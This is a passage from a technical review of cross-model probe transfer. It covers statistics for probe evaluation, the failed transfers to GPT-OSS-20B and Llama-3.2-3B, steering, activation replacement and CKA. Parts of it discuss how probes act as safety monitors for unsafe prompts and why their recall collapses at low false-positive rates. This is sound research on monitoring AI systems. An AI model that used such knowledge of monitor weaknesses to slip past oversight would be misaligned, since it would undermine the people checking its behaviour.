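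A low p-value shows that transfer depended on matching the texts correctly. This is a fairly weak test, because two models that merely recognise the same topics could pass it. The text-only classifier and a control task transferred alongside the real one provide better evidence about the property itself.

### Splits, folds and seeds

If near-copies of a prompt appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can do well by recognising them. Tsatsos therefore held out whole groups of XSTest prompts. In their XSTest experiment, Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's protocol and split the prompts at random within each class, so prompts of the same type could fall on both sides. If Duan split the prompts the same way, that may help explain why Duan's probes scored so much higher on this dataset than Tsatsos's did, though the models and token positions also differed.

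Cross-validation produces error bars that are too narrow. Tsatsos's intervals treat the results from his eight folds as independent, but any two folds share six of their seven training groups. He notes that one dataset is not enough to determine how much wider the intervals should be. He therefore relies more on agreement across the four model families and on the separate OR-Bench test.

Averages over folds can also hide where a probe fails. With one fixed layer for all folds, the Llama probe lost 0.019 AUROC on average on the distilled model. Most of this drop came from two groups of prompts: it lost 0.125 on historical events and 0.062 on privacy. It gained about 0.006 on average over the other six groups.

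A *paired bootstrap* compares two probes on the same examples more precisely than separate error bars do. The researcher draws test examples at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on the same draw and records the difference. Sadeghi and Becker compared transferred probes with models' own probes this way. In Tsatsos's OR-Bench results, the base Llama probe's AUROC had a 95% interval of about ±0.026. If the score on the chat model had an independent error of the same size, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.037. The observed gain was only 0.024, so that interval would include zero. The paired interval was 0.011 to 0.037, which excludes zero.

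Results also vary with the random seed, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. Bakker and Louizos report a transferred AUROC of 0.864 on BeaverTails, with a standard error of 0.046. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side, or ±0.20. Their mathematics experiment used the same test solutions for every seed, so its error bars do not include variation in the target model's answers.

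Rare positives add uncertainty. In one test, 1.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies to BeaverTails prompts were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by about 0.33. For OLMo-3-7B, one seed's test set contained no unsafe replies, so the AUROC was undefined.

### Model pairs that share a model

Six models form 30 ordered pairs of source and target. Each model appears in ten of them, so one unusual model can affect a third of the results. On two-option TruthfulQA, the five probes transferred to Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.464, although that model's own probe worked well. The average over all 30 transfers was 0.725, or about 0.777 without those five.

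Treating the 30 scores as independent makes the standard error too small. If all the variation came from the target models, there would be only six independent results, and the true standard error would be about 2.2 times as large. Reporting the full grid of scores and recomputing the average with each model left out shows how much the average depends on any one model. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, or even of model families.

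### When AUROC holds but the alarm fails

AUROC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor usually operates at a false-positive rate below 10%, or even below 1%, which is a small part of that range. Suppose a probe ranks one tenth of the safe prompts above every unsafe prompt and the rest below them all. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it catches nothing at any false-positive rate below 10%. A probe with the same AUROC whose scores are normally distributed, with equal variance for safe and unsafe prompts, would catch 57% of unsafe prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

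Even without such outliers, a modest drop in AUROC can greatly reduce recall. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier for d′,

recall at false-positive rate f = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(f))

On BeaverTails, average AUROC fell from 0.949 for Bakker and Louizos' own probes to 0.864 for the transferred ones. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the formula predicts a fall in recall from 85% to 61%, close to the measured fall from 82% to 64%. At 1%, it predicts a fall from 49% to 22%. On two-option TruthfulQA, where transferred AUROC was 0.731, predicted and measured recall were both 34% at a false-positive rate of 10%. The lower AUROC is therefore enough to explain the large losses in recall.

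Scores can shift between datasets as well as between models, so a fixed threshold may fail even without a transfer. Tsatsos set a threshold for each base probe that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts, which scored lower than XSTest's unsafe prompts. At the default threshold of zero, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged many of the harmless ones.

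Unlabelled data from the target model can help set a new threshold. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags the top 1% of messages has a false-positive rate between 0.9% and 1%. Measuring how many harmful messages the threshold catches still requires labelled examples from the target, as does checking a very low false-positive rate if harmful messages are common or their frequency is unknown.

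### What a report should state

A report of a cross-model probing test should include:

- the exact models and their numerical precision, the prompt format, the token positions and the layers
- the data used to fit the probe, the normalisation and the map, and every step that used target labels
- the AUROC of the source probe on its own model, of the target's own probe and of the transferred probe, in both directions
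- the scores of a text-only classifier and an untrained network on the same test examples
- how many layers, penalties, source models and anchor sets the researcher tried, and the rule for choosing among them
- what the null test shuffled, how many times, which choices it repeated, and the range of null scores as well as the p-value
- the number of positive and negative test examples, and how the split handles related ones
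- what the error bars cover (test examples, folds, seeds or models), with results for each pair of models
- recall at a stated false-positive rate, and the results at a threshold fixed before anyone looked at the target's test labels

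## Interpreting success and failure

To interpret a transferred probe's AUROC, a researcher also needs the AUROC of the target model's own probe and the variance that the alignment map explains on text not used to fit it. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination, assuming that the source probe works on its own model.

| Own probe | Transferred probe | Map on held-out text | Likely reading | Next test |
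|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Good | Both models carry the property along directions that the map matches | Transfer a control probe and compare with a text-only classifier |
| Strong | Strong | Poor | The map keeps the probe's direction and loses much of the rest | Shuffle the pairs and refit the map |
| Strong | Weak | Good | The map captures high-variance directions and misses this one, or the models encode the property differently | Refit on texts in which the property varies |
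| Strong | Weak | Poor | The alignment failed, so the result says little about the property | Add pairs, or change the layer or the normalisation |
| Weak | Strong | Good | The target carries the property, and its own probe had too few labels or a bad penalty | Retrain the own probe with more labels |
| Weak | Strong | Poor | Leaked test examples or a lucky selection are more likely than transfer | Check for duplicates and repeat the selection on shuffled pairs |
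| Weak | Weak | Good | The target probably lacks a linear form of the property at this layer | Try other layers, then a quadratic probe |
| Weak | Weak | Poor | Nothing follows | Check the labels, the token position and the layer |

The map's overall fit is only a crude guide to whether a probe will transfer. Sadeghi and Becker's results belong in the second row, because their probes transferred well through maps that explained less than half the variance of the test texts. Transferring a probe through a ridge map means predicting the source probe's scores, so checking how well the target predicts those scores is more useful. If the prediction fails on held-out alignment text, the map or the layer is probably the problem. If it succeeds there but fails on the labelled test texts, the alignment texts were too different from them.

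A probe can fail even when the target predicts the source's scores accurately, if the labels depend on the model and the source probe's rule is wrong for the target's labels. To check, the researcher can run the source model on the target's texts and compare the source probe's scores with the target's labels. This test involves no alignment, so a result near 0.5 would indicate that the alignment method did not cause the failure.

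### Mathematics on GPT-OSS-20B

The failed transfer to GPT-OSS-20B is a case where the model's own probe is strong and the transferred one is weak. In the experiment by Bakker and Louizos described earlier, probes that predict whether a solution will be correct scored 0.52 to 0.53 after transfer, compared with about 0.785 for the model's own probe.

The model's own probes also used distances to anchors, so turning activations into distances did not destroy the information. The source probes gave the distances the wrong weights for this model.

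Bakker and Louizos suggest expert routing as a possible cause. GPT-OSS-20B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. It was the only such model in the mathematics experiment, but it also differed from the others in architecture and training, so Bakker and Louizos could not isolate the effect of routing. Routing does not always prevent transfer, since probes for the correct trivia option transferred well to the same model. But the trivia probes read one token, whereas the mathematics probes averaged over 128 tokens that may have passed through different experts.

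Differences in the text could also explain the result. GPT-OSS-20B ran with its reasoning effort set to medium, so its first 128 tokens probably came from preliminary reasoning, whereas the source models were ordinary chat models that had been asked to show their work. The labels may also differ in meaning, because any solution that reached the 4,096-token limit counted as wrong. If GPT-OSS-20B often reached that limit, its own probe could have learned to recognise problems that lead to long reasoning, which the source probes would have been less likely to learn.

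Nobody has tested these explanations. A first test that takes little compute would be to run Llama-3.1-8B on the openings that GPT-OSS-20B wrote and score them with Llama's own probe. A score near 0.5 would point to the text or the labels, and a high score would point to GPT-OSS-20B's activations. Testing a second mixture-of-experts model without preliminary reasoning would then help isolate the effect of routing.

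### TruthfulQA on Llama-3.2-3B

Transferred probes for the correct option averaged an AUROC of only 0.464 on Llama-3.2-3B, even though the model's own probe was strong. The model answered just 55.8% of the two-option questions correctly, the lowest accuracy of the six models. Ranking the six by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the average AUROC of the probes transferred to them.

Weak performance does not by itself explain the failure, because the own probe shows that the information is there. But it would matter if the transferred probes mainly detect which option the model is about to choose, a possibility raised earlier. Suppose their scores reflect only the choice and the model's confidence in it, and that accuracy is the same whichever option is correct. The AUROC for the correct option then depends on how confidence relates to correctness:

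- If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the AUROC equals the accuracy, 0.558.
- If the model is always more confident when it is right, the AUROC is 1 − 0.442² = 0.80.
- If it is always more confident when it is wrong, the AUROC is 0.558² = 0.31.

The observed 0.464 lies within this range. It would require the model to be somewhat more confident in its wrong answers, which is plausible on questions designed around popular misconceptions. A researcher could test this by correlating the transferred probe's scores with the model's own log-odds between the two options.

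Poor anchor coverage is a less convincing explanation. On the same dataset, also with 300 anchors, transferred probes for the *chosen* option averaged 0.983 across the six target models when Bakker and Louizos selected the source by validation. Llama-3.2-3B must have scored at least about 0.90, the score it would need if the other five targets were perfect. Its distances to the anchors were therefore close enough to the other models' to transfer one property, though perhaps not the finer distinctions that a truthfulness probe needs.

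Coverage could matter more for GPT-OSS-20B if its reasoning text lies far from all the anchors. Drawing anchors from reasoning text would test this.

### Reading a property and acting on it

A successful transfer shows that a property is readable in both models along matching directions. The models might still use it differently, or one of them might not use it at all.

The best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it, even within one model. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the property plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers the property exactly. But the class means differ only along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) to an activation also changes the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the property.

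Sadeghi and Becker measured this difference by steering, which they did by replacing an activation h with

h + a‖h‖w

where w is a direction of unit length and a is the strength. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could win simply by disturbing the model more. The best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of class means. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective.

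They then transferred differences of class means between models and measured each one's steering effect as a fraction of the effect of the target model's own difference of means. The transferred directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect. In 11 of 12 cases (six ordered model pairs for each of two properties), this was less than the fraction of above-chance AUROC that the corresponding probes kept.

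However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under criteria fixed in advance, mostly because the steering share fell between the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8. In one case, only the probe counted as shared. In the other two, which both involved transferring sentiment to Qwen, both the probe and the steering direction counted as shared.

Part of the gap between probes and steering directions comes from AUROC flattening out near 1. Measured by the separation d′, the probes kept a larger share of their performance than the steering directions kept of their effect in nine cases, including all six for truthfulness, compared with 11 cases under AUROC. For a third property, whether the model can answer a question, probes kept 82% to 92% of their separation, and steering directions kept 30% to 79% of their effect on how often the model declined to answer questions it was unsure about.

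These results suggest that the directions for reading a property are more similar across the three models than the directions for changing it. But the maps between models may cause some of the loss in steering. A map has to predict only one score for a probe to work, but it can distort any of a steering vector's many components. Mapping the target model's own steering vector to the other model and back would indicate how much is lost through the maps alone.

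### Replacing activations to change outputs

A more direct test of shared use is to put one model's activation into another and see whether the output changes accordingly. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* with small language models, each trained on a single language. They fitted a Procrustes map for each layer on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences, then used these maps for a different task, naming capital cities.

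For example, the German model might read a prompt asking for the capital of France while the English model reads the same question about Italy. The researchers replaced the German model's activation at the word for France with the rotated English activation for Italy, from a chosen layer to the last. They counted the replacement as a success if the German model's log-probability for Rome rose. A random change should succeed about half the time.

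Rotated English activations succeeded in the German model for 85% of 870 combinations of countries. The German model's own activations for the other country succeeded in 98%, so the rotated activations kept (85 − 50)/(98 − 50), or 73%, of the possible gain over the 50% expected by chance. Across five target languages, rotated activations succeeded 66% to 85% of the time, and the target model's own activations succeeded 76% to 98% of the time. Random vectors succeeded about 50% of the time, and unrotated English activations succeeded less often than that.

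The rotation therefore carried information that the second model's later layers could use, on a task it had not been fitted to. But a test counted as a success if the answer became more likely, which is much easier than making it the model's top answer. The rotated activation might also partly convey "some other country", which would make many capitals more likely. Comparing the increase in Rome's probability with the increase for a third country's capital would separate this effect from information specific to Italy.

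*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (June 2026) used a harder test. A linear map translated activations from Pythia-160M into those of Pythia-410M, about two-thirds of the way through both models. The translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones but were no more useful than noise as replacements.

Vector length explains little of the 8.6-percentage-point loss. The translated vectors had an average length of about 0.85, compared with about 69 for the receiving model's vectors, but correcting this recovered only half a percentage point. Adding a small amount of the translated activation to the original changed the score by 0.4 points, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

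A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13°, so even if the predicted activation has the right length, the error is about 23% as long as the activation itself. If most of each activation is the same for every text, an error of that size could be larger than the part that distinguishes one question from another. The cosine for shuffled pairs would show how much of the 0.97 comes from this common part.

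The task was also unlikely to show a benefit from communication. Pythia-410M answered under 9% of the 396 questions correctly without help, and text written by the smaller model did not improve its accuracy either. The experiment is good evidence that this map's output could not replace the receiver's activations, but weak evidence that models cannot communicate through activations. Chen and colleagues' hybrids of related models, described earlier, retained much of their ability to predict text.

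Results can also differ between targets. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small neural networks to translate activations between three language models. For each of the three pairs tested, 45% to 50% of the translated activations were closer to the target's activation for the same question than to its activations for the 19 others. He then inserted translated activations into the target as it generated text, and checked whether the text was closest to the right question. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, it was in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted activations for the wrong question. It never was in the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target.

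The positive result is fragile because it rests on seven successes, and the corrected p-value of 0.047 treats 30 trials as independent although they repeated ten questions three times each. The failures show more clearly that matching activations well enough to identify a question does not guarantee an effect on the output.

Even a successful replacement does not necessarily mean that two models compute in the same way. Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search* that a stitching map can use parts of the first model's activation that have no effect on that model's own behaviour. The map also needs to produce only a few activations that make the second model give the right outputs, and need not reproduce the rest of that model's normal variation.

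His alternative learns an orthogonal matrix for each model, up to a scale factor, that separates the behaviourally relevant coordinates from the others. For models A and B, it builds the new activation for B as

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

Here Q_A and Q_B are the learned matrices, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to be exchanged and zeros elsewhere. Exchanges must produce the expected behaviour in both directions and within each model. In one task, a network is shown a number of items and must respond the same number of times, so exchanging the relevant coordinates should change only the number of responses. Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task, which a probe for the number could miss.

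### Centred kernel alignment and probe transfer

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), introduced earlier, compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs. In its common linear form, the similarities are dot products of centred activations. If K and L are the two tables, and i and j are inputs,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables. Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does.

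Zhou and colleagues used CKA to compare single-language models on translated sentences. CKA averaged 0.78 at the last layer for matching sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the models arrange sentences similarly by meaning, but it doesn't show that any particular property would transfer.

CKA and probe transfer can give opposite results because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, while a probe may use a direction with very little. Suppose each of two models has two uncorrelated coordinates, one for topic with variance 100 and one for truthfulness with variance 1. If the models share the topic coordinate but have unrelated second coordinates, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or almost 1, yet a truthfulness probe transferred between them performs at chance. If they share only the truthfulness coordinate, CKA is 1/10,001, yet a fitted map transfers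 the probe perfectly.

CKA can rate two untrained models as more similar than two trained ones. At the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, Cárdenas Piepereit found a CKA of about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for randomly initialised versions. The share of common nearest neighbours was, as expected, higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06). He attributes the reversal in CKA to a few very large coordinates in the trained models.

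The small number of inputs may explain the high score for untrained models. The similarity tests used 24 pairs of concepts, or at most 48 inputs. If CKA used the same inputs, the earlier formula d/(n + d) gives about 0.94 for unrelated activations around 800 dimensions wide.

### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2026, two groups disputed which parts of models' arrangement of examples converge with capability, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes.

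Gröger and colleagues propose an *Aristotelian* version, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which examples are close to which. Their evidence is the calibrated analysis described earlier, in which the trend with capability remained for shared neighbours but weakened greatly for CKA. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation with capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Their hypothesis is a weaker form of the Platonic one, because models that fully agreed on the arrangement of examples would also agree on neighbours.

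You et al. object that comparing shared neighbours with CKA changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local measure that records only which examples are related, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical values. The two factors can be separated by counting the links that two models share in the shortest network connecting all the examples, mentioned earlier, because this measure is global but ignores distances. This agreement also rises with capability, so convergence is not confined to neighbourhoods.

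They then add a requirement that distances agree. Each shared link counts with a weight of

exp(−|log(D_X/D_Y)|/τ)

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances, and τ sets the tolerance. As τ falls, the trend with capability flattens both locally and globally. But the stricter settings demand a lot. With τ = 1, a 10% difference in length leaves a weight of 0.91. With τ = 0.01, which they call moderate, a 1% difference already reduces the weight to 0.37. The result rules out near-exact agreement on distances and leaves room for a rougher kind.

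Capability may also be the wrong variable. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied identical networks trained on separate noisy samples of the same problem. For simple linear networks, they derived the correlation ρ between two networks' learned representations. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs to the network, and S the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Then

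ρ = S/(S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and ρ = αS/(S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

With S = 1, ρ is 0.11 for α = 0.25 and 0.50 for α = 2. By the standard formulas, the errors of these networks on new noise-free data are 1.08 and 1.00 times the signal variance, so networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different degrees of alignment. Numerical experiments with nonlinear networks and real data also showed that better generalisation need not mean more alignment. These networks are far simpler than language models, but the results show that good performance alone does not imply convergence.

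Probe transfer tests for a similarity stronger than shared nearest neighbours but weaker than equal distances. Rolling a straight line of examples into a loose spiral keeps each example's nearest neighbours, but no linear probe can then recover the order along the line. Successful transfer through a linear map therefore requires the two networks to agree on more than neighbourhoods, at least along the probe's direction. It does not require equal distances, because the map can stretch one direction and shrink another.

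This favours the view of You and colleagues that some global structure is shared. Transfer through anchors also supports it. The probes worked on each input's angular distances to 300 randomly chosen anchors, most of which are not close neighbours of the input, and no fitted map corrected for stretching. However, a probe uses only one weighted combination of those distances, so the individual distances may differ considerably between the networks.

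Neither result settles whether convergence increases with capability. Gröger et al. and You et al. mainly compared vision models with language models, whereas most probe-transfer studies compare language models trained on similar text. Researchers could test this directly by transferring probes for the same properties between image and language models of increasing capability, using captioned images as the paired inputs, and reporting the retained share for each pair of models.
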